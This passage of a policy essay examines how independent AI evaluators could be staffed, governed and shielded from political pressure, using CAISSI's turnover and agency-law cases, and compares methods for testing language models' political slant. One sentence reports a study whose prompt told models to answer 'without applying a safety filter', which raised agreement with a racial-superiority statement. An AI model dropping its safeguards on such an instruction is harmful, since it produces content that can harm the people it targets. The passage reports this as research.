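The third rule makes sense in principle, because a former OpenAI employee might want Anthropic to fail. But it would remove 40% of the staff from every test, including the people who best understand how developers train models. METR has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges, so it would struggle with 40% fewer people on each test.

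Shorter cooling-off periods would exclude fewer people. US federal employees normally have to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year. If the eight people in the example had left their companies at a steady rate, a one-year rule would affect only about two of them at any time. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly in AI, so a four-year rule would keep people away until much of what they knew was obsolete. Friendships and shareholdings last longer and need separate rules.

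Recusal can be partial. Bak-Coleman describes how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, all 20 people in the example could run tests and explain the results, but only the 12 without recent ties would decide the verdict. This keeps most of the expertise, though colleagues with ties could still influence the discussion.

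Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Former employees of AI companies may own shares worth far more than a nonprofit salary, and might not be able to sell them if the company is private, so some would turn down the job. An evaluator should probably accept losing these candidates, because a large shareholding gives a person an obvious financial interest in the verdict.

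An evaluator could ban its staff from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it and for some months afterwards. Under a similar American law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Such a ban would make the evaluator a less attractive employer, so it might have to pay more.

Limiting staff's political donations and advocacy would remove an easy target for an evaluator's opponents. But California, where METR is based, forbids private employers from stopping staff from taking part in politics. A blanket ban on donations could be illegal there, and so could choosing staff by party. An evaluator could instead ask the people who sign a report to disclose their large political donations, though this would give its opponents a list of donations to criticise.

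A ban on all public advocacy would be too broad. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier AI companies to give evaluators deep access. The signatories include a member of METR's policy staff and the head of Transluce, in a personal capacity. Evaluators know what access they need, so silencing them on the subject would waste that knowledge, even though their organisations would benefit from the access. Endorsing candidates, or campaigning for bills that only one party supports, is much riskier and adds nothing to their expertise.

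### Looking beyond the usual networks

Several suggestions in September 2026 would have bypassed the existing evaluators. According to Curi, Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser called for the programmer John Carmack to step in. Rival developers have the expertise, but they also have reasons to find fault with each other's models or to go easy on them. Carmack is widely admired and has no obvious link to effective altruism, but he founded an AI start-up in 2022. The work is also too much for one person.

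Established contractors are a more practical option. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. Recruits from security work could therefore add expertise as well as a different outlook.

By October 2026 Anthropic was working with a mixture of evaluators: METR; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and Accenture, a large consultancy. Few people would associate Accenture with effective altruism, so including it reduced Anthropic's reliance on one social network. But Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the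 developers they assess.

The forum's letter also asks companies to use several evaluators with differing viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. No single evaluator would then have to cover every viewpoint, so each could keep a team that works well together. This helps only if the evaluators recruit from different places. If they all hire former employees of the same few developers, a reader who distrusts one will have much the same reason to distrust the others.

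## Who should appoint, direct and dismiss the evaluator's leaders?

The head of an evaluator usually hires its staff and approves its reports, so whoever can dismiss the head has some influence over both. At CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, the president's administration has that power. The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and called it the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

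In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

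In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday and was out by Thursday. The Commerce Department told Mitchell it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) shows that the Post's sources were anonymous.

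People could reasonably worry about a director who had just left a company the centre tests. But a conflict-of-interest rule would apply equally to recent employees of OpenAI or xAI, and the administration announced no such rule.

The next director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

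On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

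Fall resigned in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that he left while Washington was rethinking how to police advanced models. NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to a Commerce Department statement in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, though he also wrote that Fall had resigned.

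In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information, again based on unnamed officials, that three senior people from the centre, now called CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

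Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, so the chain of command is still unclear. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might change or play down its findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of this.

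The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is mostly true of its evaluations, but in July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. The centre also still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice about testing how much AI helps people do harmful things.

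Members of both parties have asked for more reporting from the centre. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Khanna, a Democrat, asked why the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI plan had told it to study. But both letters focus on China. An unfavourable report on a Chinese model harms neither party, so the letters don't show that Democrats and Republicans would both defend a report that hurt an American company.

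### What closeness to the president could bring

Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year government loan. A bill in the House would raise the funding to $20 million. In April, members of the House argued for CAISSI's 2027 budget in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which describes NIST as "trusted and impartial".

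Some people told the Associated Press that the White House's involvement is an opportunity, because being closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

The centre lacks influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before the government cut off access in June, but that its results had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers and business leaders fought over what to do, and nobody had a legal duty to listen to the testers.

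Britain's example offers some support for keeping the evaluator close to political leaders. Its institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential than CAISSI. Recent safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British institute found in their models, but none that CAISSI found. However, the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which may explain much of the difference.

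A president can act on a private warning from a trusted adviser even if the other party distrusts that adviser, but a referee's findings have to persuade people who dislike the president.

### The same evidence under two presidents

Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, measured how much a president's name affects trust in an agency's science. They used a real dispute about spraying citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a plant disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the practice under both Trump and Biden, using the same scientific evidence each time.

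The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats online and told all of them about the disease and the spraying. They randomly assigned 80% of them to read about possible risks and then the EPA's defence. Half of this group read that the EPA had made its case under Trump and half that it had under Biden, each with a photo of that president. The scientific arguments were identical.

| Outcome | EPA under Biden | EPA under Trump |
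|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to remain legal | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Share of a $1 bonus donated to a group that opposes spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Average value placed on an $8 gift card for orange juice | $1.61 | $1.69 |

Trump's name reduced support for spraying by about a quarter. It also lowered trust in the EPA's scientific evaluation and increased donations to the group opposing the practice. A seemingly unrelated survey a few days later used gift cards to measure how much people were willing to pay for the product, and the overall difference could be due to chance.

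The president's name also affected support less than reading about the risks and the EPA's defence did. Among the remaining 20% of participants, who read about neither, 46.9% wanted spraying to remain legal. Support was about 18 points lower among people who read about both under Biden's name, and another 7.5 points lower among those who saw Trump's name instead.

Burnitt and colleagues sampled no Republicans, because they could not have recruited enough on the same platform, so their study doesn't test whether Republicans would distrust an agency under a Democratic president in the same way. They might well, since both parties reacted similarly to a warning of bias in the ChatGPT experiment.

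It is also unclear whether legal independence would help. Burnitt and colleagues call the EPA independent, but the president can dismiss its head at will, so we can learn little from the experiment about agencies with stronger protection. In a separate analysis, they studied American television news from 2009 to 2024. When programmes mentioned an executive agency's regulation, they named the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 40% of cases. For independent agencies, the share was 34%. Because these shares are close, viewers may not notice the legal difference between the two kinds of agency.

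### What the law now permits

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

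Slaughter sued and lost when the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use it must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The dissenting justices objected that the Constitution doesn't mention this kind of removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

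The Court's ruling left open whether Congress can still protect officials who have no executive power from dismissal. On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its distinct history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while her case continued.

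The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts as executive power making rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency and suing in federal court on the government's behalf. An evaluator that only tests models and publishes the results might therefore be allowed leaders who can't be dismissed without cause, though settling this would probably take another court case. An evaluator that could force developers to hand over their models, or that licensed private verifiers, almost certainly could not have such leaders.

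An evaluator needs legal powers to examine AI systems without the developers' permission, but if it has those powers, the president can dismiss its leaders over any unwelcome report.

The ruling's effect on more junior officials is less certain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language is exceptionally broad and mentions no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still protect federal workers. If later courts read the ruling broadly, a president might be able to dismiss an evaluator's testers as well as its director.

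### Four possible homes

The table compares four places where Congress could put an evaluator. Details would depend on the law that created it.

| Home | Who appoints its leaders | Who can remove them | Who controls the money | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | The president or a department head, sometimes with Senate approval | The president | Congress, though the administration proposes the budget | By agreement, or by law if Congress requires it |
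| Multi-member commission | The president, with Senate approval and often a limit on seats per party | The president, if the commission has executive power | Congress, or fees on the industry | By agreement, or by the commission's own orders |
| Body under Congress | Usually congressional leaders | Congress | Congress | By agreement, or through a committee's subpoena |
| Chartered nonprofit | Its own board or members, unless the charter gives politicians a role | Usually the same people | Donors, government contracts or a levy | By agreement, or by a law that an agency enforces |

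### An executive agency

CAISI is in an executive agency, and so is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly jobs figures. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Within hours, Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed that the figures were "rigged" to make him and Republicans look bad.

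McEntarfer was Biden's nominee, but the Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8. The law set a four-year term for the job but didn't protect its holder from dismissal. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless.

Trump had some reason to complain about accuracy, because the revisions were unusually large. But the original figures for May and June had made his economy look better than it was, so the revisions don't suggest bias against him. A career official replaced McEntarfer, and the next month's report was also weak, so there was no sign that the dismissal had changed the numbers.

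The dismissal could still have damaged trust in the data. In the YouGov polls, the share of Democrats who trusted federal economic data fell by more than half between early 2025 and early 2026. Trump's return to office probably caused much of that fall, and the polls can't show how much the dismissal added. Most Republicans trusted the data by then, so an agency could lose one party's trust and still have the support of the party in power.

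Fixed terms don't prevent dismissals. The AIP, a physics organisation that covers science policy, reported firings in 2026 at the National Science Board, whose members have six-year terms.

Congress could write the evaluator's duties into law. CAISSI has no such law now, so an administration can change its tasks or close it. Transformer reports that a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it a permanent legal basis and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business may conflict with safety. Moving it might reduce that conflict, but the president would still be in charge.

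A law could also require CAISSI to publish its evaluations, with exceptions for dangerous details. The president could still replace its director, but the new director would have to publish the results or break the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, so a duty to publish would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule protecting the director from dismissal. Congress could also require developers to give CAISSI access to their models, which is now voluntary.

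### A commission, and what happens when it deadlocks

Commissions are supposed to prevent one party from controlling an agency. Most have members from both parties, with terms that end in different years. If a commission has five members and one term ends each year, a president who has to wait for the terms to end needs three years to appoint a majority. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss all five members on the first day in office, at least if the commission had executive power.

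The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, shows the other weakness of commissions. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and most important decisions need four votes. Congress designed it this way so that neither party could use the commission against the other.

This also means three members can block a case. In her 2017 report *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel calculated that the FEC deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases in 2006 and on more than 30% in 2016. Democrats usually complain that deadlock lets people break the law. Republican commissioners have answered that most votes do not end in deadlock and that the four-vote rule protects political speech from a partisan regulator.

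The FEC can't make these decisions when it has fewer than four members. It had too few members for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020, and again in spring 2025, after Trump dismissed its Democratic chair and two Republicans left. But candidates still had to file their financial reports and the staff still published them, since neither needed a vote.

An evaluator could use this feature of the FEC. The evaluator's commissioners would be most likely to deadlock over a report that hurt one party, so it matters a great deal whether they must vote to publish a report or to withhold it. The table shows a hypothetical commission of three Democrats and three Republicans who all vote with their party.

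| Rule | Parties disagree, 3–3 | President has dismissed the three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed to publish | Report stays secret | No report can come out |
| Majority of members in office needed to publish | Report stays secret | President's party decides |
| Report comes out unless four members vote to withhold it | Report comes out | Report comes out |

The last rule works best here, because a president who dismissed the opposition's members could no longer withhold anything. But the president could fill the empty seats with compliant people from the other party, if the Senate agreed, or the commissioners could avoid bad news by voting against running a test. The commissioners would also need a fast way to remove instructions for building a weapon from a report before it was published.

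Commissions have an advantage in getting access to models, since Congress could authorize them to order developers to cooperate. Congress could also fund a commission through industry fees instead of annual appropriations, which would make it harder for either party to punish the commission through its budget. But every order to a developer would make it easier for a court to find that the commission had executive power.

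### A body under Congress

The president could not dismiss the head of an evaluator that worked for Congress. The Congressional Budget Office is the obvious model, because leaders of the two chambers appoint its director. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, so this arrangement protects the director from the president but not from a hostile majority in either chamber. The Government Accountability Office also works for Congress, but the president nominates its head, as the dispute over Eric Ueland illustrates.

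A congressional evaluator would have few powers over companies. Congress appointed some members of the original Federal Election Commission, but in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that congressional appointees could investigate and inform but could not enforce election law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

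Testing models and reporting the results looks much more like investigating than enforcing. The evaluator could sign agreements with developers, and a congressional committee could issue a subpoena if a developer refused. But the majority party controls most committees, so developers with friends in the majority might have little to fear. Developers might also hesitate to share trade secrets with an office that answers to 535 members of Congress.

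An evaluator can also lose its funding, even if its board is balanced between the parties. Congress used to have its own experts on new technology in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s. Six senators and six representatives, evenly divided between the parties, oversaw it. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office as part of a promise to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Critics argued that its reports took too long and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere.

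An evaluator under Congress would be safer if legislators needed its results, as they need the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. For example, a rule could require a test report before either chamber voted on a large government purchase of AI.

### A chartered nonprofit

Congress can also create or recognise a private nonprofit and let it choose its own leaders. It did this in 1863 with the National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect new members and the academy's president. The White House can't dismiss any of them. The academy and its two sister academies, for engineering and medicine, advise the government on scientific questions, mostly under contract.

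This independence has not protected the academies from partisan attack. *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* (Guillén, 2026) describes a letter in which Republican leaders of the House Science Committee questioned a report supporting mainstream climate science and asked about the membership, objectivity and funding of the panel that wrote it. Republicans also wanted records on conflicts of interest and on how the academies ensure a range of views, according to a press release from Rep. Franklin's office.

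These are fair questions to ask of any referee, whatever the motive. A body that elects its own members can easily drift towards one outlook, because people tend to choose others like themselves. Democrats would have the same concern about an AI evaluator whose founding board was mostly conservative.

A charter also doesn't guarantee an income. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled some of its contracts with the academies, which then cut staff. Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it created in 1967 to support public radio and television, and the corporation later closed. Many Republicans considered public broadcasters biased towards the left.

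A compulsory levy would be safer than yearly grants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees financial auditors, gets its money from fees on listed companies and brokers. Congress gave the board power to inspect and punish audit firms, so it doesn't have to rely on their goodwill.

But the board lost its independence because of that power. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down the rule that its members could be dismissed only for good cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the members, removed the board's chair in 2021 under Biden. In 2025, under Trump, the next chair left at the request of the commission's new leadership.

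A chartered AI evaluator could avoid this by leaving enforcement to a government department. The law could require large developers to let the evaluator test their models, and the Commerce Department could fine any that refused. An administration could still protect a favoured developer by not collecting the fine, but it could not dismiss the evaluator's head for telling the public that the developer had refused.

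## How can a test of political slant be fair to both sides?

A test of political slant has no objective check like the one in a hacking test. Even an evaluator with independent leaders would have to choose the questions and decide what a politically neutral answer looks like, and Democrats and Republicans disagree about both.

An accurate model would look left-wing on a test about climate science and right-wing on a test about whether rent control increases the housing supply. A test could set the neutral point halfway between the parties, at the average voter's opinion, or at a refusal to take sides. If 70% of voters agree with one party on an issue, a model that gives each side equal space is refusing to take sides but doesn't match the average voter. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

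Researchers have tried four main methods, each with a different idea of neutrality.

| Method | Who chooses the questions | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | Whoever wrote the questionnaire | The centre of its scale |
| Paired prompts | The evaluator | Equally good answers to opposite requests |
| Ratings by users | The researchers, sometimes with users' suggestions | An answer that raters think leans neither way |
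| Parliamentary votes | The politicians who proposed the motions | No fixed point, only a place among real parties |

### The federal rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes the guidance memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025. The memorandum sets two principles for these models. Truth-seeking means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means working as a nonpartisan tool that doesn't encode ideological judgements. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

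The principles can conflict when one party's leaders are wrong about a fact, because an accurate answer will look partisan to their supporters. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so a Democrat could reasonably doubt that agencies would look as hard for right-wing slant as for left-wing slant.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. He also wrote in the Forum AI article that agencies had "no established playbook" shortly before the March deadline. Hall has an interest in agencies wanting outside help, because he advises Forum AI, a company building slant evaluations with a bipartisan team of experts. But the two principles are clearly too general to be used to score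 a model.

Around the same time, the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision partly by saying his department's AI "will not be woke". If slant scores decided which companies could sell to the government, both the companies and the White House would have strong reasons to pressure the evaluator.

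### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The best-known one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, and the respondent strongly agrees, agrees, disagrees or strongly disagrees with each. The answers produce two scores from −10 to +10, one running from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Most studies using this test on large models have found that the models lean left and libertarian.

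Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much the result depends on how researchers give the test. They used eight freely available models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 set-ups that varied, among other things, the language (14 in all), instruction wording, option order and answer labels.

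The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. But the choice of language often changed a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the wording of the instructions and the answer format also had an effect. One set of instructions told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

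A shift of 0.8 points would not turn a strongly left-wing model into a right-wing one. When the researchers told one Gemma model to act as a believer in free markets, its economic score moved from −2.7 to +6.9. Smaller shifts matter more when an evaluator ranks models with similar scores, since a change of language could reverse their order.

Debevc and colleagues also found that a model can get a misleading score even when its answers don't depend on the statements. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social scale, which would make it look authoritarian. The researchers reversed the options and their labels in some set-ups to cancel out such habits. After this correction, however, a model that answers at random scores in the exact centre.

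The smallest Gemma model's answers to individual statements pointed left or libertarian 50% of the time, as they would by chance, compared with about 70% for the largest. Someone who saw only the final scores might have thought the smallest model was balanced.

By contrast, telling the largest Gemma model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder without changing which side they favoured. The share of its economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. The test's centre is also a questionable target, because the test dates from 2001 and its centre doesn't represent average opinion in any country today.

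A single left–right score would hide some differences between models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models with private code and weights were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than freely available ones, and concluded that tests with one scale are not enough.

Answers to direct questions about specific disputes can also depend on the language used. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international ones such as who owns Crimea. They then added arguments for one side or both, reversed the question, or translated it. The model's position stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases. Changing the language had the largest effect, and answers tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. An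 American evaluator that tested only in English might therefore miss differences in the answers Spanish speakers get.

### Paired prompts

People ask chatbots to explain a policy or write an essay, but rarely to fill in a questionnaire. A slanted model might do these tasks better for one side. To test for this, an evaluator writes two versions of the same request, such as one asking for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and the other in favour of Republican healthcare policy. The evaluator gives each version to the model separately and compares the answers.

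Anthropic did this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each pair on whether the two answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately graded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help. Only some of the tested models received their usual standing instructions, known as a system prompt.

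| Model | Even-handedness score | Had its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, so the comparison with GPT-5 isn't quite fair. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can make an appreciable difference and that it could not keep everything constant. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the later models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

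Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The company had a commercial reason to look neutral, and it wrote the questions and supplied the grader. But it released the questions and grading instructions, so a sceptic can repeat the test with another grader.

In Anthropic's own test, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two AI graders could agree because they share a bias. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, which suggests that AI graders may judge neutrality differently from people.

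The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only called the issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. This difference affected Llama 4's score the most, so part of its low result depends on the choice of grader.

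A single percentage also leaves out the direction of any slant. A score of 94% on 1,350 pairs means that about 81 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether all 81 favoured Democrats or about half favoured each party, but only the first result would be evidence of political slant. An evaluator should report the two directions separately.

Pairing works best for questions about values. If a user asks what research supports each side of a factual dispute, and one side has much better evidence, two equally persuasive answers would mislead people.

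OpenAI uses a related method. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings of each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another OpenAI model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political views;
- amplifying them;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
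- covering only one side of a question that has several;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had more effect than angry conservative ones, which comparing average scores would not have shown.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. The share of political answers that were biased would be more useful.

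### Ratings by users of both parties

An evaluator can ask people from both parties to judge a model's answers instead of deciding for itself what counts as neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the answers and rated their slant, making about 180,000 judgements.

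On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. This agreement is stronger evidence of a left slant than complaints from Republicans alone, because people tend to see neutral coverage as biased against their own side. That tendency, called the hostile media effect, would by itself have made Democrats think the answers leaned right.

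Raters thought OpenAI's models leaned left the most, about four times as much as Google's. On average, they saw the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as close to neutral. They rated the models from Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, so the politics of a company's owner seem to be a poor guide to how people will see its models.

When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted and better, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". They may have been fairer, or they may have kept the same lean in milder language, as Gemma's did when Debevc and colleagues told it to be a centrist. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

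People's ratings of slant cannot show whether an answer is true. This matters less for most of the 30 questions, which were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some facts and principles may need to outweigh users' perceptions. Hall also said that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. That is a problem because developers have replaced the models people rated in 2025.

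### Comparison with parliamentary votes

Researchers can also compare a model with real politicians. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) uses motions from three national parliaments.

| Country | Years | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
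| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues removed the introduction to each motion, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only what the motion proposed. They then told each model to vote for or against it. For Spain, the models could also abstain. Political scientists had already placed most of the parties on an economic scale and a cultural one. Chen and colleagues calculated how the parties' votes related to those positions and used that relationship to place the models on the same scales.

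The models came out mostly centre-left on economics and agreed more with left-wing and green parties than with conservative ones. The cultural results varied more. In the Netherlands, the models were closer on cultural issues to moderate parties, such as the Christian Democrats, than to the progressive parties they resembled on economics. Chen and colleagues tested fairly old and small models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

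With thousands of motions, a badly worded one has little effect, and nobody can accuse the researchers of picking questions to suit themselves. But politicians chose the motions, and a model that tended to approve any proposal would appear close to whichever parties voted for the most motions, whatever the model's own politics.

This method would be harder to use in the United States. The majority party's leaders largely decide what the House of Representatives votes on, so a model's apparent position could change when control of the House changes. Comparing a model with two parties also provides far fewer points of comparison than comparing it with 15.

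### Must a well-behaved model lean left?

These methods have different flaws but mostly point to a left lean. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that people should expect this lean and not treat it as a defect.

Developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. According to Hagendorff, being harmless in practice means avoiding things like hate speech and discrimination, which fits progressive ideas about fairness. Conservatives tend to care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and sanctity, but developers' guidelines don't require models to promote these. Being honest means following the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites research by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be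 more truthful increased their left lean. On this view, removing the lean would make a model less harmless or less honest.

One objection is that the lean isn't inevitable but results from the guidelines developers chose. Hagendorff shows that the current guidelines have more in common with liberal morality, but a company could write guidelines that gave weight to loyalty or tradition.

People also disagree about what harm is. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a child, and supporters of abortion rights believe banning it harms women. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle which side is right.

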